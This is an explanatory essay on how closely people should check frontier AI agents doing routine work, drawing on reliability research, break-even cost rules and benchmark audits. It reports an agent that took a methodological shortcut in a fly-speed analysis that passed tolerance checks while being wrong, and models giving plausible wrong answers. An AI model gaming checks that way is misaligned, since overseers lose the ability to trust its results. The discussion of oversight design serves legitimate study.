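# How much supervision frontier language models need on simple tasks: why practitioners disagree and what evidence would settle it

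## What the dispute is about and who holds which view

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write text in reply to text. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models. In late 2026 they include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. On its own, a model can only write. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, so that its output can run a program, edit a file or send a message. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and acts on the environment it operates in. Somebody has to decide how closely a person should check what an agent does, and people who know frontier models well disagree about this even for simple office work.

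Suppose a company comes in on Monday to 200 emails from customers who have moved, changed their phone number or want a different contact person on file. A clerk would open each email, find the customer in the database, change one field and go on to the next. An agent with access to the mailbox and the database can do the same work. Supervision, meaning any human check on what the agent does, could then take several forms:

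- The clerk approves every action. The agent stops before each change and shows the customer, the old value and the new one, and the clerk clicks yes or no some 200 times. To know whether a change is right, the clerk still has to read the email behind it, so the agent has mostly saved typing.
- The clerk reviews the finished result. The agent works through the batch and hands over a list of changes, which the clerk compares with the emails. This is quicker, but an email that the agent skipped leaves no line in the list.
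- The clerk audits a sample, say 20 of the 200 changes. If two of the 200 are wrong, a random 20 will miss both about four times in five. Over months the samples show how good the agent is. They say little about this Monday's batch.
- The clerk watches the agent work and steps in when something looks off, provided the clerk can read as fast as the agent acts.
- Nobody checks. The first person to see a mistake is the customer whose invoice went to the old address.

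The choice is hard because this work invites silent errors, which are wrong results that look finished and show no sign of trouble. The agent can update the wrong record when two customers share a name, enter a new address in November for an office that will move in March, or copy an old address from the signature of a forwarded message. In each case the address looks plausible, and nothing in the database marks the mistake. Most of the argument about supervision is about errors of this kind.

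Companies can mix these forms. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "action gating", where the agent needs explicit approval only before a consequential step, and "batch review", where it completes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together. The company in the example might gate deletions and review everything else in a batch. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes steering, where a person narrows the agent's permissions before it starts, for instance so that it cannot delete a record, and supplies the context it will need. Steering prevents some mistakes but does not check for the rest.

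Feng and McDonald's group classifies agent autonomy by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Their main claim is that how much an agent does alone is a design decision, which developers can make separately from how capable the agent is. Developers can require a very capable agent to ask before each step, or let a mediocre one run alone on a narrow, well-defined job. Showing that a model can do a task is therefore not enough to show that it should do the task unsupervised.

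### Three meanings of "simple"

People who say that simple tasks no longer need checking may mean tasks a person could do quickly, tasks whose results are easy to check, or tasks where a mistake does no harm. The customer records example is an easy case because it fits all three descriptions to some degree, but many tasks fit only one.

A task can be short, easy to check or low-risk without being the other two. When a customer writes "please stop everything", a clerk needs ten seconds to decide whether they want to leave the mailing list or cancel their contract. The decision is hard to check because a second clerk has only the same three words to go on, and a wrong guess could end a contract the customer wanted to keep. A duty roster for a hospital ward can take a planner most of a day, but anyone can check in a few minutes whether each shift has enough nurses and whether somebody is down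 for two shifts in a row. A bad roster can leave patients unattended. Sorting twenty years of office party photographs by who is in them takes days, and so does checking the result, but nobody is hurt if a face ends up in the wrong folder.

Passi and Singh describe real cases in which a task that sounds simple is hard to check. In one, researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two of the American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to produce the two city names. To see how they had reached that answer, a user would have had to read a log of 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper.

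The other case comes from a computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork. The scientists there had an agent compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The proper procedure is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the final numbers fell within the permitted tolerance and the agent passed. The team found the shortcut, which the lead researcher called "numerically right but methodologically wrong", only when it went through the steps. With another set of flies, the same procedure could have given a wrong answer in a file that looked just as tidy. The laboratory also described a smaller problem. One programming language counts from zero and another from one, and an agent that moves data between them without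 adjusting for this shifts every label by one video frame, while the plot still looks plausible.

Both tasks are short and routine for a competent person. This is the most useful sense of "simple task" because it doesn't imply that the task is also easy to check or harmless to get wrong. Those two properties have to be established for each task.

### Who would hand the work over

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as a model that can take over tedious computer work. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists filling in online forms, organising a calendar and updating customer records. OpenAI says Astra is skilled at operating a computer, and is better than earlier models at working out what the user meant and keeping within the limits the user set. According to OpenAI, it fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, so users can delegate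 to it "with greater confidence".

OpenAI still expects users to do some checking. By its account, the model waits for the user on consequential decisions. Separate software monitors the model's reasoning and actions and stops whatever looks unauthorised, and a user may have to review an action before a paused task continues. The clerk would hear about the odd emails but never the ordinary ones. This works only if the model can tell which emails are odd, and the forwarded message with the old signature does not look odd. OpenAI also charges by the amount of text the model processes, so it is worth consulting people without that financial interest.

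Latent Space, a publication for engineers who build with AI, had early access and came to a similar view for its own field. Its writers ran more than 20 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models handle text) through Astra on practical jobs and concluded that models of this class are "fully capable AI Engineers". Much of what impressed them was one agent supervising others. The main agent would start 20 to 50 agents, read their logs, fix the problems it found and run the jobs again, which is work that might otherwise fill a junior engineer's week. The writers say they are not qualified to judge the demonstrations of computer use, science and security, and computer use is the skill that OpenAI advertises for customer records. They also say they wrote about Astra because OpenAI gave them generous trial limits. Engineering is an easier test than most office work, because a broken program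 often fails visibly, unlike a wrong phone number.

Individual users report much the same on a smaller scale. In *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, Jozefiak (2026), who runs a personal agent overnight and admits to liking Anthropic's models, recalls that Claude Fable 5's output rarely needed fixing. This is useful testimony about the errors Jozefiak noticed, but it can't cover any that went unnoticed.

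Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, is harder to place. Mollick writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the unevenness of Anthropic's newest model is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" (invented statements presented as fact). In one trial, Mollick asked the model to turn a notoriously hard literature course, which the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, into a website for the general public. Mollick and other AI systems checked the result and found no major errors. But the first version was accurate and joyless, the next was a children's game with bells to ring, and the explanations of the poems ignored what Auden had said about them. The model noticed none of these problems itself, though it fixed each one within minutes once Mollick pointed it out. Mollick is not sure whether the cause was the model, a difference in taste or a vague request.

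In another trial, Mollick asked for a business that would need at most twenty minutes of human attention a month. The plan was good enough to impress a teacher of business students. Mollick stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business, and guesses that it would take a few hours of human work a week. On Mollick's account, the person's job has moved from catching false statements to judging the quality of the work. That may well be true of large creative projects, but it is weaker evidence about the clerk's emails, because Mollick looked closely at a handful of one-off pieces, and an agent that spoils one customer record in 500 could have produced all of them.

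### Who would keep a check, and why

A group at Princeton University thinks benchmark scores, which make up most of the evidence for handing work over, are the wrong kind of evidence. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the usual score is accuracy, the share of tasks that the system gets right. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. Say two agents each get 180 of the 200 records right. If the first agent's errors are always on foreign addresses, the company can send those to the clerk and let the agent handle the rest unsupervised. If the second gets a different twenty wrong each time, the clerk has to check all 200. Accuracy also gives a formatting error the same weight as an accidental deletion.

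They propose measuring reliability separately from accuracy, using criteria from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. A reliable agent does the same thing when given the same email again. It still works when a customer words the request differently or the database responds slowly. It reports lower confidence on the records it gets wrong, so people know which ones to check. When it fails, the damage is limited. They conclude from their measurements that reliability has improved much less than accuracy.

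In *New Paper*, a summary for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a tool that helps a person can be less reliable than an agent that works unattended, because somebody reviews the tool's output. They suggest that companies consider setting a reliability threshold that an unattended agent must pass before release. Where the stakes are high, they would worry about how the failures are distributed until accuracy reached 99.9 to 99.999 per cent. If the clerk's 200 emails came in every week, 99 per cent accuracy would mean two wrong records a week, 99.9 per cent would mean one every five weeks, and 99.999 per cent would mean one in nearly ten years. Few companies need that last level of accuracy for phone numbers, and the Princeton group does not ask for it there.

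Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that they could be wrong, partly because their choice of measures involves judgment. Accuracy might rise so far that the pattern of failures stops mattering. Reliability could also be improving quickly, even if more slowly than accuracy, since a straight line fitted to their data reaches perfect reliability in three years. They doubt this projection because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before.

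Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, judges how much supervision models need one task at a time rather than for routine tasks in general. The approach began with its *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which the researcher Anson Ho tested agents on the tasks of Ho's own job, partly because benchmarks all seemed to be running into the same limits. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often compare models with earlier models instead of with people and favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train towards them. Epoch therefore takes tasks from its own work and grades the models by the standard it sets for its employees. It considers a task automatable only if a model meets the whole standard, since otherwise a person still has to review and fix the output. To make the test resemble handing work to a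 new hire, Epoch gave each model about as much context as a new hire would get and one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

No model has met the standard so far, and Hong (2026) found the same for the November models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Epoch has nevertheless dropped one task, basic chart-making, from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. That success rate is far below 99.9 per cent, but it can be good enough here because a bad chart is usually obvious at a glance, so checking takes almost no effort. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026), an engineer applies the same reasoning to software, considering how much autonomy each task deserves and what verification would justify it.

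Mitchell and colleagues, two of them at the AI company Hugging Face and one at the research institute Data & Society, doubt that a human check works whenever somebody applies it, as everyone discussed so far assumes. They argue that an agent produces more than a person can read, that people who approve one request after another stop reading what they approve, and that people who no longer do the work themselves lose the skill to judge it. They summarize this as "oversight degrades the overseer". They still want companies to check agents' work, but to design the checking as carefully as the agent, with breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and known errors planted in the agent's output to see whether the checker finds them. They agree that better displays of what the agent did would help, but these would not make the checker less tired.

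### Where the views collide

Several of these people could agree with each other more than they appear to, because they address different questions. Latent Space reports what a model can do with an engineer at hand, Epoch asks whether the work is good enough to use, and the Princeton group asks how an agent behaves when it fails. A company could accept all three answers and, for example, let an agent change phone numbers alone, have the clerk approve every change to bank details, and keep research design for its staff. In OpenAI's own arrangement, the model similarly proceeds on routine matters and waits on consequential ones.

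Other differences can't be reconciled this way. If Mollick is right that simple errors are no longer the problem, the unpredictable failures that worry the Princeton group should be disappearing from routine work too. The two views can't both be true of the same model, but they may be true of different ones, since the Princeton group measured models older than Fable 5.2. Repeating the measurements on current models would show how much of the disagreement comes from comparing older models with newer ones.

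The second disagreement is about how well people catch an agent's mistakes. The Princeton discount for assisted use assumes that the reviewer catches a good part of what goes wrong. Epoch makes the same assumption when it leaves mistakes for a person to fix, and OpenAI relies on it when Astra pauses for the user's decision. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the discount is smaller than it looks and shrinks as agents improve. Passi and Singh argue that an agent that is right nearly every time can be harder to supervise than a bad one, because people grow complacent and miss the rare failure. A company that moves from an agent with many visible errors to one with few could therefore miss a larger share of them. The total number missed might still fall, depending on how fast attention declines compared with the error rate, which can't be determined from a benchmark.

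They also disagree about whether human oversight will ever become unnecessary. Passi and Singh think it will always be needed, since failures are a normal part of turning a loosely stated goal into a plan and a plan into actions. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over one task after another as models reach the required standard. OpenAI says it is aiming for models that keep within their authorised limits so dependably that its protections are never triggered. The Princeton group accepts that oversight could in principle end with enough nines of reliability, but does not think agents built on language models are on course to reach that level. The Epoch view seems the most natural starting point for simple tasks, because models already meet the standard on some of them, though only those where a person can catch a failure at a glance.

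Part of the dispute would remain even with perfect data, because it concerns who bears the consequences of a mistake. Passi and Singh borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a user who takes the blame for a failure that other people's choices made likely. The clerk who clicked yes 200 times is in that position. A developer that sells the agent, a manager who counts the hours saved and a customer who missed a legal notice can agree on the error rate and still want different amounts of checking. They could settle how many silent errors a current frontier model leaves in a batch like Monday's, and how many of those the clerk would find.

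## How error rates, losses and review costs decide whether checking pays

To decide whether a clerk should check an agent's work, a company needs four numbers: how many silent errors the agent leaves in a batch, what share of them the clerk would find, what an uncaught error costs, and what the clerk's time costs. Checking pays if the errors the clerk would find would cost more than the clerk's time. People who disagree about supervision often have different numbers in mind and don't state them.

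### The break-even rule

Take an agent that enters suppliers' invoices into a firm's accounts. Call the probability of a wrong entry p, the share of wrong entries that a checker finds d (the detection rate), the loss the firm avoids by catching one L, and the cost of one check c. A check turns up an error with probability p × d, and each error it turns up saves L. Checking every invoice therefore pays when

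p × d × L > c

Suppose one invoice in a hundred goes in wrong, the checker finds 80 per cent of the wrong ones, and a check costs $1. The checker then finds one error for every 125 invoices, so each error found costs the firm $125. A firm that loses $50 on a wrong invoice should not pay that, and a firm that loses $500 should. Both use the same model and accept the same data about it. Leaving aside the cost of putting errors right, the average invoice costs them this much:

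| Loss per uncaught error | Nobody checks | Somebody checks every invoice |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0.50 | $1.10 |
| $125 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| $500 | $5.00 | $2.00 |

By the same formula, each firm should change its policy when the error rate crosses c / (d × L). The $50 firm should start checking if more than 2.5 per cent of invoices are entered incorrectly, and the $500 firm should stop if fewer than 0.25 per cent are.

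Manufacturers faced the same choice with incoming parts. In 1986 W. E. Deming, who criticized how they sampled those parts, proposed inspecting every part if the defective share exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a bad one. This is the rule above, assuming the checker misses nothing. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, finds no fault with the logic but points out that the cost of accepting a bad part is hard to assess, because most of it is damage to the firm's reputation.

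Firms can also get L wrong by using the loss from a typical error instead of the average loss across all errors. If 99 out of 100 mistakes cost $50 each and the other sends $50,000 to the wrong account, the average loss is about $550. A firm with those losses should check every invoice.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a rule for documents such as invoices and bank statements that counts all errors remaining after review. Review pays if it lowers the error probability by more than c divided by L. When the reviewer only misses errors, this gives the same answer as before. If the reviewer also spoils one correct invoice in 200, review lowers the error rate from 1 per cent to about 0.7 per cent instead of 0.2, and the break-even loss rises from $125 to about $328. This matters more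 with a better agent, because there are more correct entries to spoil and fewer wrong ones to catch.

The detection rate also varies, since a checker can look for ten seconds or ten minutes. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) lets the checker choose how long to look. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average if there is one. Repairing it on the spot takes 10 minutes, while missing it leads to a loss of 600 minutes later. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85 per cent of drafts are wrong (5 divided by 590). Above that rate, a checker who knows the true error rate keeps looking until about 0.85 per cent of drafts still contain an undetected error, whatever the starting rate. So a better model reduces checking time, but the same number of errors reaches the customer until the model is good enough to go unchecked.

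A checker who trusts the model too much appears to save time. If the true error rate is above about 8.5 per cent and the checker believes it is a tenth of that, the apparent saving is about 12 minutes a task, but the missed errors turn it into a loss of 33.5 minutes. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that compared figures in AI-written briefs with company filings. Given the true error rate, the reviewer checked either every figure or none, switching near the break-even point. When Lijo told it that the drafts had a tenth of their real error rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and the share of briefs in which it let a wrong figure through rose from zero to 22.5 per cent. The experiment used a single model with explicit costs, so it doesn't show how people would behave.

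A firm can learn the error rate, p, only by checking. Before the $500 firm stops checking, it should have good evidence that the rate is below 0.25 per cent. The usual statistical rule, which both Lijo and Lonkar give, requires about 1,200 audited invoices with no errors for 95 per cent confidence. Lonkar adds that invoices from the same supplier template are not independent evidence, so the firm needs more than that.

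Whether to check is a separate decision from whether to use the agent. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, treats the cost of checking rather than the frequency of errors as the limit on deployment. When checking is much cheaper than doing the work, as when a tool copies fields out of a document, the tool saves money even if a person reviews everything. If typing in an invoice by hand costs $4 in wages, the $500 firm gains from an agent that costs it $2 with full review. The agent saves little in work that is mostly judgement, because checking takes nearly as long as deciding.

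### Errors a company can predict

So far every invoice has had the same chance of being wrong. Suppose instead that eight of the ten errors in 1,000 invoices fall among the 100 from new suppliers. In that group the error rate is 8 per cent, and a check is worth $3.20 to the $50 firm and $32 to the $500 firm. Among the other 900 the rate is about 0.22 per cent, and a check is worth 9 cents to the first firm and 89 cents to the second. Both firms should now check only the invoices from new suppliers, even though an error still costs one firm ten times as much as the other.

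*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) gives the general procedure for a reviewer with limited time. The reviewer ranks the cases by the expected saving from reviewing each one, then works down the list until time runs out or the expected saving reaches zero. The ranking requires an error estimate for each case, which average accuracy doesn't provide.

Two measures that use repeated attempts come closer. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Chen, Tworek, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it for programming, where automatic tests can pick out an attempt that works. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Yao and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed it for work such as customer service, where the agent has to get the same request right every time. They estimate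 it by running each task several times, calculating the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, and averaging that share over the tasks. If nine of a task's ten runs succeed, 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 80 per cent.

Two agents can both average 90 per cent over the same ten tasks but differ in how consistently they succeed. A steady agent always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on the tenth, so its pass@8 (the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds) and its pass^8 (the chance that all eight succeed) are both 90 per cent. An erratic agent succeeds nine times out of ten on every task. Its pass@8 is 99.999999 per cent, but its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent.

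The steady agent is like the one whose errors were all on foreign addresses. A company can give the one task it gets wrong to a person and leave the other nine unchecked. The erratic agent is equally likely to fail on any task, so the company has to check them all. Routing depends on somebody recognising the difficult task before the agent does it. A foreign address is easy to spot, but somebody has to search the database to discover that two customers have the same name.

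The erratic agent's one advantage is that a second run can expose its mistakes. If its errors are independent, one run is right and the other wrong on 18 per cent of tasks, and a person could review only those. Both runs fail on only 1 per cent. The steady agent would give the same wrong answer twice, and the agreement would make that answer look more trustworthy.

An evaluator who raises the overall average of 90 per cent to the eighth power gets 43 per cent for both agents, which hides the difference between them. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass^k has to be calculated for each task separately, before any averaging. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) use this as a test: a large gap between the measured pass^k and the k-th power of the average is a sign that the runs are not independent attempts with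 one common success rate. For the steady agent the gap is 47 points.

Real agents fall somewhere between the two. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's count of repeated runs from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. When a model attempted a task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs had been independent. Failures therefore cluster on particular tasks, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to route work, although the company still has to find out which tasks those are.

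### From single steps to whole tasks

Even a small error rate per step can make a long task likely to fail if every step must be right. An agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, chance of completing 100 independent steps without a mistake. To complete all 100 steps 99 per cent of the time, it would need to get about 99.99 per cent of steps right. These figures assume that the agent never repairs a mistake and that one error doesn't make the next more likely. Experiments on long series of steps show that errors are not independent.

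The compounding argument also applies only to steps that depend on one another, as when a wrong figure in step 3 feeds into everything up to step 100. If a model processes a batch of 200 customer emails at 99 per cent accuracy, the chance of no errors is 13 per cent, but on average 198 of the 200 records are right and the two wrong ones don't affect the others. The break-even rule is the better guide for such a batch.

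Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to whole tasks, measuring a task's length by the time a person would need to complete it. Ord assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that human time. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and each agent has a half-life H, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It completes a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/H).

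To find the length at which the agent succeeds 99 per cent of the time, set this expression to 0.99 and take logarithms:

t/H = ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 = 0.01005 / 0.6931 ≈ 1/69

An agent that completes half of all eight-hour tasks would therefore succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about seven minutes, and 99.9 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to 42 seconds. If this is right, an agent can often complete a day of skilled work and still be too unreliable to do a 15-minute task unsupervised. The same agent could then justify both Latent Space's enthusiasm and the Princeton group's caution.

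The half-life calculation rests on strong assumptions. Ord explains the constant failure rate by supposing that a task consists of many subtasks in a row, that failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents are bad at recovering from errors. The calculation also assumes that the time a task takes a human is a fair measure of its difficulty for a machine, which METR (2026) gives several reasons to doubt. The tasks that agents can handle are 40 to 100 times shorter in work that involves looking at a computer screen than in software work, partly because the models' vision is poor. An agent that operates a customer records system through the screen is doing such visual work, so a half-life from programming tasks would overstate its reliability.

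In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gives up the constant rate and accepts a new analysis in which the chance of failure falls as a task proceeds. More of the failures then come early, so for a given half-life agents do better on long tasks and worse on short ones than a constant rate would predict. With the typical value that Ord reports for the rate of decline (a shape parameter of about 0.6, where 1 would mean a constant rate), the 99 per cent length drops from a 69th of the half-life to roughly a 1,160th. The agent with the eight-hour half-life would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of up to 25 seconds. But a different curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99 per cent length some twenty times greater. Ord calls these lengths "deeply uncertain", which seems right, since most of the data come from tasks where agents fail much more often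 than once in a hundred.

Zhao disputes the new explanation as well. If half the tasks in a set are easy for the agent and half are hard, with a constant failure rate within each task, then among the longest tasks the agent succeeds almost only on the easy ones. The success curve for the whole set therefore flattens out, just as it would if the agent became less likely to fail as it worked. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that the kind of curve people have fitted to these data can't rule it out, however good the data.

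Running the same task twice can help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate stays constant during a task, and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, a model is exactly as likely to succeed in both runs as it is to succeed once on tasks twice as long. If the failure rate fell during a task, two successes would be less likely than one success on the longer tasks. Zhao finds no model in METR's data for which this is clearly the case. For five of the strongest models in the older of METR's two data releases, including GPT-5 and o3, the results suggest that the failure rate rises. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao says the assumptions behind this analysis can't be verified from the data.

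The dispute matters in practice because it affects which tasks a company has to check. If an agent fails on short tasks because a minority of them are hard for it, the company can learn to recognise those and send them to a person. If the agent can fail unpredictably on any short task, the company has to check them all or accept the losses.

### Limits that come from the task

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, a theory paper from July, looks for limits in the task instead of the agent. Some requests don't contain enough information to determine the right answer, and no model can make up for that. Majumdar defines a task's reliability ceiling as

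R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the correct output Y before anyone has seen the input X, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty which the input removes. No model can score above the ceiling, because a model works from the input and can't add information about the right answer that the input lacks.

Suppose half of customers' emails ask to leave a mailing list and half ask to cancel a contract. Four in five are clear, and the rest read "please stop everything", which is equally likely to mean either. Before opening an email, the clerk faces one bit of uncertainty, the same as in a coin toss. After reading it, 0.2 bits remain on average, so the ceiling is 0.8. A perfect reader who guesses on the unclear emails would be right 90 per cent of the time, so a company shouldn't treat R* as a success rate.

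Majumdar splits the gap below 1 into a part that more information could close and a part that nothing could close, which gives three kinds of task. In a fully verifiable task, such as arithmetic or a formal proof, the input determines the output. An ideally verifiable task lacks some information that exists elsewhere, as with the unclear emails, where the company could ask the customer. In an unverifiable task, such as creative writing, the right answer depends on taste.

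Models write one word fragment at a time, so an early mistake can cause errors in everything that follows. Majumdar argues that these errors stay local in code, where most dependencies are between neighbouring parts, but spread through a poem, where the ending may depend on the first line. A checker who corrects the text as the model writes it can limit the damage if mistakes are visible near where they occur.

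R* is only an upper limit, so Majumdar's conclusion that firms can automate fully verifiable tasks directly doesn't follow. The limit is 1 for adding a column of figures with any language model, including early ones that often got the sum wrong. It is also 1 for copying the total from a legible invoice, but the agent in the invoice example still gets one in a hundred wrong, and the $500 firm still loses $3 per invoice if it stops checking.

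The word "verifiable" makes the advice sound safer than it is. Majumdar uses it to mean that a single right answer exists (or a set of equivalent ones), which doesn't guarantee that the agent's answer is easy to check. A person may have no quicker way to check a long sum than to add it up again. The theory also leaves out the loss from an error. Majumdar acknowledges that the advice is qualitative and that an economic model, with prices for verification and added context, is still missing.

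The theory is more useful for deciding what not to automate yet. If an email doesn't reveal what the customer wants, a better model won't help, and the company should have the agent ask the customer. For tasks with a ceiling of 1, the company still has to measure the error rate and apply the break-even rule.

### Repeated attempts instead of more nines

Rabanser and colleagues propose a reliability threshold for unattended agents, but there is a good argument that nothing important changes when an agent crosses it. A company can let an unreliable agent try again and give a person whatever it still fails. As the agent improves, the company pays for fewer retries and less human help, so its costs fall gradually. On this view, there is no reason to wait for 99.9 per cent reliability.

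A simple calculation supports this when failures are obvious. Suppose an attempt costs 50 cents and a person would charge $10 for the task. Another attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 5 per cent. An erratic agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time needs an average of 56 cents' worth of attempts per task. At 99.9 per cent it needs 50 cents' worth, so the extra reliability saves 6 cents. Retrying doesn't help a steady agent, so the person does every task it fails. The average cost is then $1.50 at 90 per cent, 60 cents at 99 per cent and 51 cents at 99.9 per cent. Reliability saves more in this case, but the savings still grow gradually.

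Silent errors undermine the argument, because nobody knows that another attempt is needed. Eight attempts at an invoice are no better than one unless somebody checks which of them is right, so the company still has to apply the break-even rule. Total cost doesn't jump when a firm stops checking at the break-even point, because both policies cost the same there, but further improvement becomes more valuable. While the $500 firm checks everything, cutting the error rate by a tenth of a percentage point saves it 10 cents an invoice, because the checker would have caught most of those errors anyway. Once it has stopped checking, the same improvement saves 50 cents.

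The argument also assumes that a company can buy human help in small amounts. If someone has to work the night shift in case the agent gets stuck, the wage is the same for one call as for fifty. The company saves that wage only when the agent is reliable enough to run without anyone on shift. A reliability threshold makes sense for such a company, though it would depend on the shift as well as the agent.

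Irreversible actions are a harder case, because a second attempt doesn't undo the first. If an agent pays the wrong supplier and then pays the right one, the firm has paid twice. The firm needs every attempt to succeed, so the relevant measure is pass^k rather than pass@k. The check also has to come before the action. If the average payment is $20,000, the agent picks the wrong account once in 1,000 payments, and the money can't be recovered, a check that finds 80 per cent of such errors saves an average of $16 per payment. At $1 a check, the firm should keep a person checking those payments even though the agent is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

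## Tests of easy questions and of long series of easy steps

A company can stop checking a model's work once the model's error rate falls below the break-even point. Researchers have tested how low that rate gets on the easiest work, using questions that most people can answer and long series of steps that are each easy. Because the researchers know the right answers in advance, they can count silent errors, which a company usually can't.

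### Easy questions and faulty answer keys

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for a level of difficulty low enough that language models make no mistakes, but did not find one. They tested 32 models: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. The models had to add numbers, solve anagrams, name the largest city near a given place, answer science questions and transform short texts, for instance by extracting the domain from an email address. The researchers worded each kind of task in 15 ways that a user might naturally choose.

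The difficulty rating was the percentage of people expected to get a question wrong. Zhou and colleagues estimated it from features such as the number of carries in a sum, which they calibrated against a survey. The ratings imply that people make errors fairly often. For example, 35% are expected to get 24,427 + 7,120 wrong.

The models did better on easier questions but still failed on some of the easiest. No LLaMA model got even 60 per cent of the easiest questions right. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, although it was nearly perfect on easy science questions. The newer models declined fewer questions than the early ones and more often gave plausible but wrong answers, some of which human checkers overlooked.

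These figures are outdated because the models date from 2020 to 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they picked the examples by hand, so the collection can't be used to estimate an error rate.

A model can also lose marks because the question or the answer key is wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up samples from 15 popular benchmarks to find out how many errors were the models' own. They gave each question to several frontier models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers and deleted flawed questions. They deleted one problem because it gives the number of cattle stalls as ten at the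 start and twenty at the end. They called the cleaned sets "platinum benchmarks" because a reliable model should be able to score 100 per cent on them.

Cleaning the benchmarks removed many of the models' apparent errors. Vendrow and colleagues deleted 26 of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and the average number of errors per model fell from 10.1 to 5.2. On SVAMP, another set of elementary word problems, the average fell from 18.8 to 4.3. But all 24 model configurations still made errors on the remaining 274 GSM8K problems, ranging from one error for the best to 19 for the worst.

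On the simplest set, where each problem takes one arithmetic operation, 19 of the 24 configurations answered all 150 questions correctly. This is weak evidence for dropping a check, because by the usual statistical rule, 150 correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to 2 per cent. That is eight times the break-even rate for the firm that loses $500 on a wrong invoice.

Some of the remaining errors followed patterns. When Vendrow and colleagues asked which of two historical events happened second, three models named the first event in more than 85 per cent of newly generated examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up a quotient that was already a whole number. In one problem, 4,422 pupils needed buses with six seats each. The model correctly calculated 737 buses, wrote that nobody can hire a fraction of a bus, and answered 738. It made this mistake in 20 per cent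 of similar problems whose answer was a prime number, a pattern few companies would anticipate when deciding which answers a person should check.

Faulty answer keys are still a problem in 2026. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited six physics benchmarks and traced 63 per cent of the error cases they examined to faults in the benchmarks. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), correcting the labels in a test of word meanings raised frontier models' scores by ten points. A frontier model's score of 90 per cent on an old benchmark may therefore be close to the highest that the answer key allows.

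### What 2026 models still get wrong

*The Shared Word* (2026), the closest recent parallel to Zhou's study, groups Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.3 per cent of the puzzles with three correct judgments and 72.5 per cent of the 43 with none. Without reasoning, it solved 87.4 per cent of the puzzles with three correct judgments. Even at the highest setting, the model missed about one in twenty of the puzzles that people found easy, though it solved most of those that people got wrong.

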